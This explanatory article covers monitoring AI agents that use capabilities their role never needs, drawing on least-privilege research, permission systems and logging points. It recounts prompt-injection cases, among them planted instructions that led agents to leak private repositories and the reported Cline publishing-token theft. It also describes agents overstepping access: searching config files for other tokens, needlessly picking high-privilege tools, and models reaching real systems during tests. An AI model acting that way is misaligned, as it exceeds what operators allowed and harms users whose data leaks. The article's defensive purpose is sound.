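# Flagging AI Agents That Use Capabilities Their Role Should Never Need

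## What it means for a capability to lie outside an agent's role

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and maintain servers. This work requires access to real systems, and an agent usually has more access than it needs. One way to catch an agent that has gone wrong, whether through error, attack or a fault in the model, is to raise an alarm whenever it uses access that no legitimate version of its job would require.

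An assistant might have a single role, or standing job, of summarising the open issues in one code repository. A repository holds a project's source code and its history, often on a site such as GitHub. An issue is an entry that reports a bug or asks for a feature, and almost anyone can write one on a public repository. When a user asks for a summary, that request is a task within the role. The software passes the request to the model with a list of tools, which are functions the model can call by writing a name and some arguments. The model calls the tool that lists issues, and the software sends the request to GitHub with a credential called an access token, a string of characters that identifies whom the request is made for and what it may do. GitHub checks the token and returns the issues. The software adds their text to the model's input, and the model either calls another tool or writes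 the summary. At a lower level, the programs on the agent's machine make system calls, which are requests for the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network address.

A capability is any permission, tool, credential, network destination or system call that an agent can act through. (The word has an older, narrower meaning in computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses it for an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object.) Capabilities differ by what the agent acts on as well as by what it does. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a permission as an operation paired with a resource. Reading issues in the project's repository and reading issues in the user's private repository are therefore two capabilities,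 even if the agent uses the same tool for both.

### Granted, needed and used

A capability lies outside an agent's role if none of the role's legitimate tasks require it. Any use or attempted use of such a capability should trigger a flag, which is an automatic report to whoever runs the agent. This applies whether or not the agent was granted the capability. Ordinary access control only checks use against what was granted, so an action can pass every access check and still be flagged.

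For the issue summariser the combinations look like this:

| What the assistant does or tries | Granted | Needed | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the issues of its own repository | Yes | Yes | None |
| Reads code in another, private repository | Yes | No | Flag |
| Opens a file of cloud passwords on its host machine | No | No | Refusal and flag |
| Reads the comments under an issue, with a token that lacks that permission | No | Yes | Refusal, then a corrected grant |

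Need must be defined carefully because two tools can often do the same job, so neither is strictly necessary. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) ranks tools by privilege. A choice exceeds need if a tool with lower privileges would also complete the task and the agent has not yet ruled that tool out. Suppose a user asks what is on the calendar today. An agent that answers through a tool with access to the whole workspace, including mail and files, has exceeded need even if the answer is right. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) presents a training method based on a similar idea. Each task has a "sufficient-authority envelope", and the method penalizes only privilege beyond it.

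The capabilities an agent needs also change from one task to the next. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a browser agent on GitLab, another code-hosting site. If the user wants a comment on issue 745, the agent must be able to write in the comment box. If the user then wants a summary of that issue, the agent should no longer need to write anything. A phone app's developer can list its permissions in advance, but an agent has only a request in plain language, and the next request may be different.

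A never-needed list contains the capabilities whose use by a given role should always raise a flag. It avoids part of this difficulty because its author only has to predict what no request within the role could need, rather than what each request will need. The list is coarse, however, and suits agents with narrow jobs. For the summariser, posting a comment is always out of role. A general coding assistant will need nearly every capability for some task or other, so N grows until it almost fills G and little remains to flag.

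### Why agents hold more than they need

Excess access was normal long before AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (scripts that run automatically on events in a repository), 99.8% of which had more privileges than they needed. Neither figure is about AI agents, but agents reach the same systems through the same access controls.

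Part of the problem is that credentials are coarse. With an older type of GitHub token, an assistant that needs two read-only tools on one repository gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, across every repository the user can access. A narrower token exists, but people choose the broader one because their next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may concern a different repository. Default settings are also broad. GitHub (2025) lists the default toolsets of its server for agents as repositories, issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and users, so anyone who wants only the tools for reading issues has to configure that.

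The rest of an agent's excess access comes from habit. Microsoft's guidance for organisations that deploy agents describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick. When the work expands to fixing the problems the agent finds, the team grants write access, again more broadly than it intended, and moves on. Temporary access also becomes permanent when it has no expiry date.

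The software company Cline used an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to triage the issues users opened in its repository. According to Willison (2026), the agent was allowed to use the tools Bash, Read and Write. Bash is a shell, a program that runs whatever command it receives, so allowing it gave the agent access to a very large share of what the machine could do. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown actor reportedly obtained the credentials for publishing Cline's software by hiding instructions in material the agent read and tampering with a cache that GitHub's automated jobs share. On February 17, 2026, someone reportedly used a still-valid token to publish an unauthorised version, which installed another agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. Cline revoked the token that day and said it had found no evidence that user data was exposed. An agent that sorts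 issues has no reason to touch a shared build cache, so a monitor that compared its commands with its job would probably have flagged something before the release.

### Least privilege, allow-lists and deny-lists

Grants like Cline's violate least privilege, one of the eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. It holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it makes improper use of a privilege less likely and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone suspects misuse. That last point is closest to the logic of flagging, because when few programs should ever use a capability, anything else that uses it stands out. For agents, the minimum set of privileges has to change with the current task, and wider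 access should require someone's explicit approval.

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is to write rules as allow-lists rather than deny-lists. An allow-list names the permitted actions, and the system refuses or reports everything else, while a deny-list names only the forbidden actions. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred allow-lists because their mistakes are easier to notice. If an allow-list omits a legitimate action, the system refuses it and somebody soon complains, but if a deny-list omits a dangerous action, the system lets it through and normal use may never reveal the gap.

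A monitor that only reports has the same problem in a milder form. If it flags everything outside an allow-list, it raises a false alarm whenever the agent uses a capability it needs but the list omits. A never-needed list is a kind of deny-list, so it misses any danger its author didn't think of. Some capabilities haven't been classified either way. For example, it may be unclear whether a summariser should look up the profile of the person who opened an issue, but this probably doesn't justify an urgent alert. A system can use both lists, refusing or quietly logging anything outside the allow-list and requiring a person to review any use of a capability on the shorter never-needed list.

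### Why flag an action as well as block it

Removing a capability that an agent does not need is better than watching for its use, but removal is often impractical. A token's issuer may not offer a narrower scope, a shell is hard to restrict to the few commands a job requires, and an agent with several tasks may need a capability for one task that it should not use during another. When an operator cannot remove the excess capabilities, a flag may be the only warning that the agent is using them.

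Blocking a request without flagging it also wastes evidence. If the summariser requests access to a private repository and the system refuses, the refusal does not fix whatever prompted the request. A hidden instruction may still be in the text the model is reading, and the model may next try a route that no rule covers.

Parkinson and colleagues simulate such a case to illustrate their proposed permission system, in which an agent draws on a budget to get temporary access. The agent is summarising public issues when it meets a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. It starts requesting private repositories, one a minute. Four minutes after the first request, it tries to publish, and a fixed rule blocks it. It obtains eight repositories before its budget falls short. The owner is then warned, eight minutes after the first request, by a single request for 22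 more repositories in the middle of an issue summary. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. The agent was a general coding assistant, and its owner had approved access to private code in advance. If its only role had been to summarise public issues, a never-needed list would have raised a flag at the first request.

Saltzer and Schroeder discussed a related idea, "compromise recording", which means ensuring that breaches leave a trace rather than preventing every one. Their example was an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, which a thief can get past only by damaging the cabinet. They doubted the approach would suit computers, where a clever attacker can undo the damage and erase the record. Similarly, an agent that can write to the log of its own flags can delete them, so the log has to be somewhere the agent can't write. And a flag for publishing a secret comes after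 the harm, which is a good reason to keep blocking whatever one can.

### Four causes of out-of-role use

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a setting in which a second model vets a coding agent's actions, and gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous.

An agent may step outside its role because it is overeager, meaning that it understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens instead of asking for permission. An agent can also misjudge what an action will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. Another cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of an instruction in a public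 repository that caused an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The model may also be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model it releases for misalignment.

Agents use out-of-role capabilities even without an attacker, and Yang and colleagues measured how often. They built 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools, three with low privileges and three with high privileges. Any of the six could do the task. The researchers also made low-privilege tools fail occasionally with temporary faults, such as connection errors, that higher privileges would not fix. Six of the eleven models tested used a high-privilege tool needlessly in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and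 GLM-5. Tool failures made needless use more common. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in 5 scenarios, but turned to one in 13 scenarios after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two.

The tools were simulated and newer models have since come out, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The pattern is more useful for building a monitor. Many flags will probably come from agents that hit an error and looked for a way around it, and those flags are correct even though there was no attack.

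A monitor can flag an action without determining why the agent took it. Suppose the summariser pushes a code change. It may have decided to fix a bug it had read about, confused its repository with a test copy, followed an instruction in an issue, or pursued an aim of its own. In each case the recorded action is the same, and it is not on the list of things a summariser needs. The cause matters afterwards, when somebody has to decide how to respond. The premise that monitoring should work even if nobody can trust the agent comes from research on AI control, a branch of AI safety. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a similar line of work in computer security that treats the model as an untrusted component.

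### What the method promises, and its two weak points

The check compares an action with a list, so it does not require inferring the model's intent or relying on the model's account of its reasons, which may be mistaken or misleading. It should also produce few false alarms. If the list is correct, every flag marks a real violation, even when violations are rare.

The first weak point is that people write the lists of capabilities a role should never need, and they forget things. Anthropic compiled a list of permission rules that would let its coding agent run arbitrary code, including unrestricted shell access, script interpreters such as Python, and the like, and conceded that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". A monitor that watches for the shell but overlooks interpreters will miss the same command when it is run through an interpreter. Listing a capability that the role occasionally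 needs brings back the false alarms.

The other weak point would remain even with a perfect list, because an agent can do harm with the capabilities its role permits. With only its two read-only tools, the summariser can leave a serious security report out of its summary or repeat a false claim that someone planted in an issue. An agent with a wider role can also do harm by combining permitted capabilities. It may have good reason to read private files, read text from strangers and send messages, but doing all three in one session can leak the files, even though each call is within its role.

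## Writing down what a role needs and what it should never need

A monitor needs a list to check against before it can flag anything. There are four main ways to produce one. A person can declare the list from the agent's job description, software can learn it from logs of successful runs, a language model can derive it from each request, or an analyst can work it out by studying the code of the agent's tools. These methods tend to go wrong in different ways.

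| Method | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring | Job description, tool documentation | A fixed list for the role | Omits dangers nobody thought of; trusts misleading permission names |
| Learning from logs | Records of legitimate runs | How often runs use each capability | Misses rare legitimate uses; includes wasteful ones |
| Deriving from requests | The user's request, tool descriptions | A temporary list for one task | Too narrow if the request is vague; too broad if the model misjudges it |
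| Analysing code | Source code and instructions of the tools | An inventory of what the tools do | Misses behaviour that appears only under certain conditions |

### Needed, plausible and never needed

A capability list is better with three categories (needed, plausible and never needed), because with only needed and never needed, its author has to guess about everything in between. A capability is plausible if ordinary tasks don't require it but an occasional legitimate one might. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, call such actions "task-ambiguous". Their example is sending a report to an outside address, which is fine if the user asked to share the report but a violation if the user wanted only a local summary.

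Only a never-needed capability should raise an alarm by itself. Suppose an issue summariser runs 1,000 times a day and has a good reason to open a linked pull request in 2% of runs. An alarm on that capability would go off 600 times a month without any attack. If an attacker also made the agent open a pull request once that month, the real violation would be one flag in 601, and the reviewer would probably have stopped reading them. A never-needed capability has almost no legitimate uses, so a single use is strong evidence of a violation. Uses of capabilities that the role sometimes needs are still worth logging. If the agent opens an odd pull request and then tries to read a private repository, the reviewer can use the log to work out where to look for a planted instruction.

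An entry on any of the lists usually has to name more than a tool. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a bank transfer. OAuth is the standard that many web services use to let a program act on a user's account without the user's password. An ordinary OAuth permission can allow an agent to make transfers, but it can't limit the agent to sending $100 to Bob. When the researchers simulated calls that used the right tool but changed the amount or the recipient, every call passed a check of the tool alone. An agent that pays suppliers needs to make transfers, but transfers to accounts outside the supplier register may well belong on its never-needed list.

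*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes a tool call by the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, the target, the arguments, the scope of the delegated authority and the session. Most entries in a list of what a role should never need can name just an operation and a target.

### Declaring the list from the job description

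In the simplest method, someone who knows the job goes through the agent's tools and asks which of the agent's tasks would need each one. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends limiting agents to the tools their defined tasks require, and names access to every available tool as a common mistake. A declared list has the advantage that nothing the agent reads can change it.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against a set of rules. Some of these rules, called "generic policies", work much like a declared never-needed list. A person writes them, and they stay fixed across all tasks. The system applies them before any task-specific rule, so no later rule can permit what they forbid. On ASB, a benchmark of attacks on agents, hand-written rules cut the attackers' success rate to zero. Those rules drew on human insight that the automatic version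 of the system lacked, so the result is probably closer to a best case than to what a busy team would achieve.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, are more sceptical of hand-written rules. They argue that writing correct rules takes security expertise, and that rules fixed in advance often can't keep up with changing tasks. The second objection has less force against a list of what a role should never need, but the first is harder to answer because permission names can mislead. Zhu and colleagues used official documentation to work out which operations each OAuth permission allows in ten services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. In Google Calendar, the permission whose name suggests it covers reading all events allows fewer operations than the one for reading public events. In Outlook, "Mail.Read" allows some operations that "Mail.ReadWrite" doesn't, although the names suggest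 otherwise.

Their system, MiniScope, ignores the names and computes the smallest set of permissions that covers a given set of calls. It solves this problem:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), so that at least one chosen permission allows each call

Here x(v) is 1 if the system chooses permission v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of operations that v allows. The computation is necessary because permissions overlap. For 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations, any one of several permissions would be enough. Zhu and colleagues also asked five language models to find the smallest set. The three proprietary models succeeded 70–83% of the time and the two open ones 20–34%. Newer models would probably do better, but a solver finds the smallest set every time and adds only a few percent to the running time.

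The same calculation can expose permissions that an agent's tools don't need. Zhu and colleagues applied it to connectors, the components through which ChatGPT and Claude reach services such as Gmail, and found six that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only tools for reading mail, but it requested permissions that allowed 50 operations, including changing and deleting mail. The smallest sufficient set of permissions allowed 32. The connector's permissions therefore allowed at least 18 operations that none of its advertised tools required, and these are good candidates for a never-needed list.

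But a task may have more than one minimal set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope uses its cost formula to choose between alternatives, and that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best answer is unique. If two sets would each be enough for a task and neither contains the other, a permission missing from one may still be a legitimate choice. It would be safer to put a permission on the never-needed list only if it is in none of the minimal sets, and to treat any permission in at least one of them as plausible.

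### Learning the list from logs of good runs

Learning what is normal from many examples is an older idea than AI agents. In 2014, Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues presented CHABADA, which looked for Android apps whose behaviour didn't match their descriptions. It grouped more than 22,500 apps by the topics in their descriptions, recorded which sensitive functions each app's code used, and flagged apps that were unusual for their group. Sending text messages would make a weather app stand out, but not a messaging app. CHABADA flagged 56% of a set of malicious apps without being trained on known malware.

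CHABADA compared code rather than logs, but its approach carries over to agents. A new agent with no history can be compared with other agents in the same role. However, this method can flag legitimate actions because they are unusual and miss excessive ones because they are common. For example, if most weather apps collected their users' contacts, it would not flag a weather app for doing so.

For an agent, the input is a record of tool calls from runs that someone has judged legitimate, and the output is a count of how often those runs used each capability. This measures use, which can differ from need. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to update a rent payment. It repeatedly fetched the list of recent transactions, asking for more each time, before it called the function for scheduled payments. In the log of that run, the unneeded transaction tool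 would look essential. Agents also tend to pick more powerful tools than a task requires, which adds more unnecessary capabilities to the record. And if a hijacked run gets into the logs by mistake, whatever it used will seem to be part of the job.

Logs are more useful for testing a never-needed entry than for deciding what is needed. Suppose a legitimate run uses some capability with an unknown probability p. If runs are independent, the chance that n of them all leave it unused is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound:

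p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n independent legitimate runs never use a capability, its legitimate-use rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. The rate is therefore below about 1 in 100 if 300 such runs never use the capability, and below about 1 in 1,000 if 3,000 never do.

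Even after 3,000 clean runs, an agent that runs 1,000 times a day could still raise about one false alarm a day from that capability. The 95% confidence also applies to only one capability at a time. To be 95% confident about all 38 unused tools together, the author needs a bound of about 6.6/n, or roughly 1 in 450 for 3,000 runs.

The rule assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones. An agent that maintains servers may never have restored a backup in 3,000 runs, yet restoring one may be the most important thing it ever does. It is also easy to overestimate how independent the runs are. An assistant that summarises the same repository every hour completes 3,000 runs in 125 days, but these runs are nearly identical and provide little evidence of what a different user would ask for. A count of zero is informative only if the agent could have used the capability or the log includes failed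 attempts. A clean log can therefore support an entry, but the entry should also have a reason that comes from the job itself.

### Having a model derive the list from each request

When a role is so broad that a fixed list leaves little to flag, a model can instead write a short list for each request. It should do so before any text from outsiders can influence it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, a system for coding agents that does this. Before the repository's contents or any tool output is available, CapScope predicts the most authority the task could need. That prediction is the upper limit for the whole task, including any helper agents the main agent starts.

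A request may not contain enough information to determine which tools an agent will need. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, Progent's model allows only a search for that email. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent mail, posted to Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting messages. A planted instruction could prompt a proposal in the same way. Progent therefore passes each proposed change to an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. A change needs approval if it would allow any call that the old rules forbade, and otherwise takes effect automatically.

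Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test setup automatically approved every proposed widening of the rules. Rules derived from the request alone and never changed cut it to 2.5%, and human review of every widening cut it to zero. Only 6% of the proposed changes widened the rules, so reviewing them shouldn't take much time. On ASB, a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining failures involved hostile tools with names and descriptions close to those of useful ones.

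PAuth, the system Sharma and colleagues propose, also checks the arguments of each call. Every service in a task uses a model to translate the user's request into a short program, then computes from that program which calls it should receive. If the request is to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account, Chase should receive one call, which transfers a quarter of that balance to Citi. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, a payment of $100 goes through, but a payment of $101 prompts a question to the user.

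PAuth stopped all 634 off-task calls in its test. It also let all 100 legitimate tasks run without asking the user anything, but only after the researchers rewrote some requests to spell out every detail. With the original wording, 71 ran without a question. The other 29 requests left something out, such as which channels a new colleague should join. Real users often write like that, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark tasks were favourable. If the model mistranslates a request, it will usually cause a false alarm, because PAuth asks the user about any call it has no rule for. That is reasonable for a permission system, but a monitor that worked this way would raise many false alarms.

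In *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a model chooses from prewritten policies instead of writing its own. The system is for agents that operate a web browser, where the same click can read an email or delete one depending on what is on the screen, so it checks the requests that the browser sends to the website. The site's developers list what each request does and write policies for them, such as a maximum price for a purchase. The model picks the policies that suit the task and fills in the values. The best models did this with over 94% accuracy.

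Even so, an error rate of a few percent is large here. An agent that runs 1,000 times a day could start with the wrong policy in dozens of those runs. Parkinson and colleagues note that an estimate of what a task requires can be too narrow or too broad. As with any allow-list, people are more likely to notice when it is too narrow.

MiniScope computes the smallest set of permissions that the agent's plan needs, then asks the user for any that the agent doesn't already hold. Zhu and colleagues show how this can catch an attack. A user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event, and the email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and the user sees a request for full access to the mailbox. But the user still has to notice that replying to an email doesn't require deleting it, because the permissions are minimal only for the plan,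 which an attacker may have influenced.

AgenTRIM narrows the choice of tools at each step of a task. By default, it treats tools that change something as high-risk and tools that only read as low-risk. The agent keeps its low-risk tools for most steps. When it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets just the tools it proposed, and a second model has to approve each call. On AgentDojo, the success rate of attacks fell from 24.3% to 2.3%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 71.1% to 77.1%. This isn't directly comparable with Progent's result because, although both teams used GPT-4o, the attacks succeeded at very different rates against their undefended agents. Most of the attacks that still worked against AgenTRIM used a single planted instruction, to visit a certain website. A read-only tool can do that, so the system let it through about half the time. Anyone who writes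 a never-needed list therefore shouldn't assume that read-only tools are harmless.

These systems let a monitor judge plausible capabilities, which a fixed list can't settle. They are less suitable as the only source of alarms, since their lists contain errors that change from one request to the next. One way to combine the approaches is to keep a fixed list for the role and let a model narrow it for each task. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* outlines such a design, with a ceiling for each role, a classifier that judges the current task, and a ban on certain combinations of permissions.

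### Analysing the code of tools and skills

The other methods all assume that somebody knows which tools the agent has and what they do, but the documentation may be incomplete, wrong or written by an attacker. Betser and colleagues built a program that checks the agent itself. It searches the agent's code for anything that looks like a tool, writes a prompt that should trigger each candidate, runs the agent in a controlled environment and examines the record to see whether the tool exists and what it did. Across 500 agents with different selections from a pool of 20 tools, the program found 99.7% of the tools and reported none that didn't exist. Without running the agent, the code search produced about 3.5 nonexistent tools for every real one.

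Tools that don't appear in the code, such as those an agent may load from an outside server, are harder to find. When the researchers removed some tools from the inventory to simulate this, a further search by a model recovered only 14–22% of them. The model did much better when it had a checklist of names to try. A team that buys an agent from a supplier should therefore ask for a list of the agent's tools, even if the team also plans to scan the code.

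Wu and colleagues analyse skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people download to extend what an agent can do. The stated purpose of one real skill, "deep-work", is to record periods of concentrated work and chart them. Its instructions also tell the agent to send the report to someone on the messaging service Telegram, along with details of the user's machine, its network settings and the command history. A user who asked for a chart would see it and might never learn that the agent had also been told to send this information.

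Their system, SkillScope, first maps the steps in a skill's instructions and code and marks those that don't clearly fit its stated purpose. It then generates realistic requests that would lead to each marked step and runs the skill twice for each request, once as written and once with the step removed. An action is over-privileged if the request didn't authorise it or if the task still succeeds without it. This test would also help with logs, because it separates the capabilities a run needed from those it used but didn't need.

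SkillScope scored an F1 of 94.53% on 200 skills that the researchers had labelled by hand, half of them over-privileged. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations found, and 100% is perfect.) The researchers then applied it to 68,312 skills from public marketplaces. It marked suspicious steps in 8,328 and confirmed over-privileged behaviour in 6,590, nearly one in ten of all the skills.

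Those 6,590 skills aren't all malicious, and an excess action belongs on a never-needed list only if it is excessive for every task in the role. SkillScope assesses an action against a particular request, and the same action may be legitimate for another. It can also miss excess actions because it relies on models to judge whether a request authorised an action and whether the task still succeeded. It can't detect behaviour that is neither visible in the skill's files nor triggered during the test runs, and Wu and colleagues exclude attacks hidden in the outside software packages that a skill installs.

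### Three lists for the GitHub assistant

The assistant that summarises issues in one GitHub repository is a good example for combining the methods. Its broad token lets it use about 40 tools in every repository its user can access. For a user with 50 repositories, that is around 2,000 combinations of tool and repository. The role needs two of them: listing the assigned repository's issues, and reading one of those issues with its comments.

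A first draft of the lists can come from the job description. All 16 tools that write go on the never-needed list, because summarizing doesn't require changing anything on GitHub. The other 22 read-only tools take more thought, and some belong on different lists depending on what they read. For example, reading an issue is needed in the assigned repository, plausible in a public repository that one of the issues links to, and never needed in any other private repository.

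| List | Capabilities | Response to use |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | List the issues of the assigned repository; read one of them and its comments | None |
| Plausible | Read a file, commit or pull request in the assigned repository that an issue mentions; read a linked issue in a public repository; look up the public profile of someone who opened an issue | Log |
| Never needed | Use any tool that writes, in any repository; read anything in another private repository; run a shell command; open a file of passwords or tokens | Flag |

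The last two never-needed entries are there because the assistant runs on a machine that may have a shell and stored passwords. They are unrelated to the GitHub token, so an author who looked only at the list of GitHub tools would probably forget them. Network destinations belong on the list too, but the author first has to find out which servers the assistant's software routinely contacts, for example to get updates. The code or the logs should show this.

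Developers can then test the draft against logs. If 3,000 varied and legitimate runs include no attempt to read another private repository, the rate in legitimate runs is probably below 1 in 1,000, and the job description gives a reason to expect zero. If 12 of those runs opened a linked pull request, the observed rate is 0.4%, which is too high to trigger an alarm on each use but about right for a plausible capability. A model that reads each request could narrow the list of plausible capabilities further, for example by ruling out pull requests when the user asks only for the titles of open issues.

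The lists depend on exactly how the team defines the role. If the team decides that the assistant should post its summary as a comment, commenting in the assigned repository becomes needed, and the other writing tools stay on their current lists. The team should also replace the broad token with a narrower one that can only read the assigned repository. GitHub would then refuse most of the never-needed actions that go through the token, but they should stay on the list because a refused attempt should still be flagged.

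## Choosing where to watch: credentials, tool calls, network traffic and system calls

The never-needed list for the GitHub assistant covers writing to a repository, running shell commands and opening password files, and no single log records all of these. GitHub can log which repositories someone read with the assistant's token, but not which files were opened on the assistant's machine. The operating system can log those files, but its logs can't be used to distinguish a request for the assigned repository from a request for somebody's private one, because both are encrypted connections to GitHub.

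A monitor can watch at four points: the services that accept the agent's credentials, the software that carries out its tool calls, the network connection out of its machine, and the machine's operating system. Each point suits different entries on the list and has different drawbacks.

### Credentials

When an agent reads an issue or changes a file in the cloud, the service that receives the request can log which credential came with it. Microsoft recommends that the logs show the agent's identity, the role and scope it used, the resource, the action and the time. They should also name any user the agent was acting for and include an identifier that links the entry to the tool call that produced it. A never-needed rule applied to these logs pairs an identity with an action, for example "the issue summariser reads a private repository other than its own".

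Such a rule works only if the agent has its own identity. Suppose the summariser shares a service account (an account for software rather than a person) with a job that commits new code every night. The summariser should never write anything, but a rule against writing would raise a false alarm each time the job ran, until somebody deleted the rule. A rule against reading private repositories would also raise false alarms if the assistant used its user's personal token, because the user has good reasons to read them. Microsoft therefore recommends a dedicated identity for each agent, with a named owner and a written purpose. It also advises keeping that identity the same from task to task and granting any extra permissions temporarily.

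The access log sits on the service's own machines, where the agent usually can't alter it. It also records an attacker's use of a stolen token from another computer, which nothing on the agent's machine could reveal. But it omits actions that don't involve the credential, such as deleting a local file or sending data to a server that requires no login. Some services log changes but not reads, which is worth checking before writing a rule about reads.

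Access logs take little effort to run because the service does the recording. Most of the effort goes into setup, when somebody has to create the identities and then collect logs from several services that each use a different format.

### Tool calls

The software that runs the agent handles every tool call before it runs, so it can record the tool's name and arguments. A never-needed rule can forbid a tool entirely, such as the one that merges pull requests, or forbid certain arguments, such as any repository name except the assigned one. This is also the easiest place to record context, such as the user's request and the issue the agent had just read. With that context, a reviewer who gets a flag may find the planted instruction within a minute.

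Logs have to include the agent's tool calls. Microsoft warns that a log of only the model's responses looks like an audit trail but is useless for an investigation, because it omits the tools the agent called and the permissions it used.

Comparing a name and a few arguments with a list takes almost no time. Asking a model to judge each call is slower, and the model may be wrong. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a case in which the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 refused 31 of a coding agent's 39 harmless calls. It prevented the attack, but only because the agent never got far enough to call the malicious tool.

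The main weakness of a tool call log is that it doesn't record what a tool does once it is running. If the call is "run this script", the log contains the script's name and perhaps its output, but not the files it opened or the servers it contacted. The log misses less when an agent has only narrow tools, such as one that lists issues and one that reads an issue, than when it has a shell.

### Network traffic

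A firewall or a proxy (a server that passes on requests for other machines) can record where the agent's traffic goes. The simplest policy is to block outbound connections to all but a short list of destinations and treat each blocked attempt as a possible flag. The summariser needs to reach GitHub and the service that runs its model, and perhaps a server for software updates, but never a file-sharing site or Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

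Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default during 2026. In July it reported three incidents in which Claude models, working without such a block, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. An outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told that it wasn't. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on the environment's configuration when it needed several layers of defence.

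Anthropic now asks outside testers to run such tests by default in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that can connect only to the model's own service. The access keys for that service stay outside the sandbox, and testers check the configuration before every test. In its own tests, Anthropic also runs a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a good reason to flag connections separately from blocking them. If a block is missing, there are no refused connections to count, but a monitor that reports any successful connection to the outside would still raise a flag.

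How much a network rule can specify depends on the equipment. Joos and Pradel point out that a basic connection record shows only a numerical address and a port, and that the contents are usually encrypted. Installing a software package and sending stolen data to an attacker both appear as a connection to an address on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic.

Their system, AgentBouncer, therefore forces all outside traffic through a proxy that decrypts web requests. The proxy records the full web address, the data sent and the method, which is usually GET for reading and POST for sending. A rule can then allow the summariser to read from GitHub but flag it for posting there. ceLLMate likewise checks browser agents through their web requests, since clicks alone reveal little. For connections that aren't web requests, the proxy may still be able to read only the destination and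 port.

Network monitoring misses anything that stays on the machine, and without decryption it also misses misuse of a permitted site. The list of permitted destinations is short for a summariser but hard to write for a coding agent that reads documentation across the web. Decryption requires every program on the agent's machine to trust the proxy's certificate. The proxy also handles passwords and private data in readable form, so it needs strong protection.

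### System calls, from mail servers to agents

On the agent's own machine, a monitor can record system calls, including those made by any script the agent runs. In the mid-1990s, security researchers used such records to detect attacks, and they tried both writing the list of allowed calls by hand and learning it from examples.

Written specifications came slightly earlier. In 1994 Fink, Levitt and Ko published work on specifying which operations a privileged Unix program should perform. A privileged program runs with an administrator's powers, so an attacker who takes it over can do great damage. Ko (1995), in *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs*, explains that existing detection methods required knowing a program's vulnerabilities in advance, and these were often subtle and hard to find. A description of what the program should do doesn't require that knowledge.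 Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt (1997), in *Execution monitoring of security-critical programs in distributed systems*, developed this into a real-time detector that scanned audit trails for violations. They wrote specifications for 15 privileged programs, and their approach also covered attacks on undiscovered vulnerabilities.

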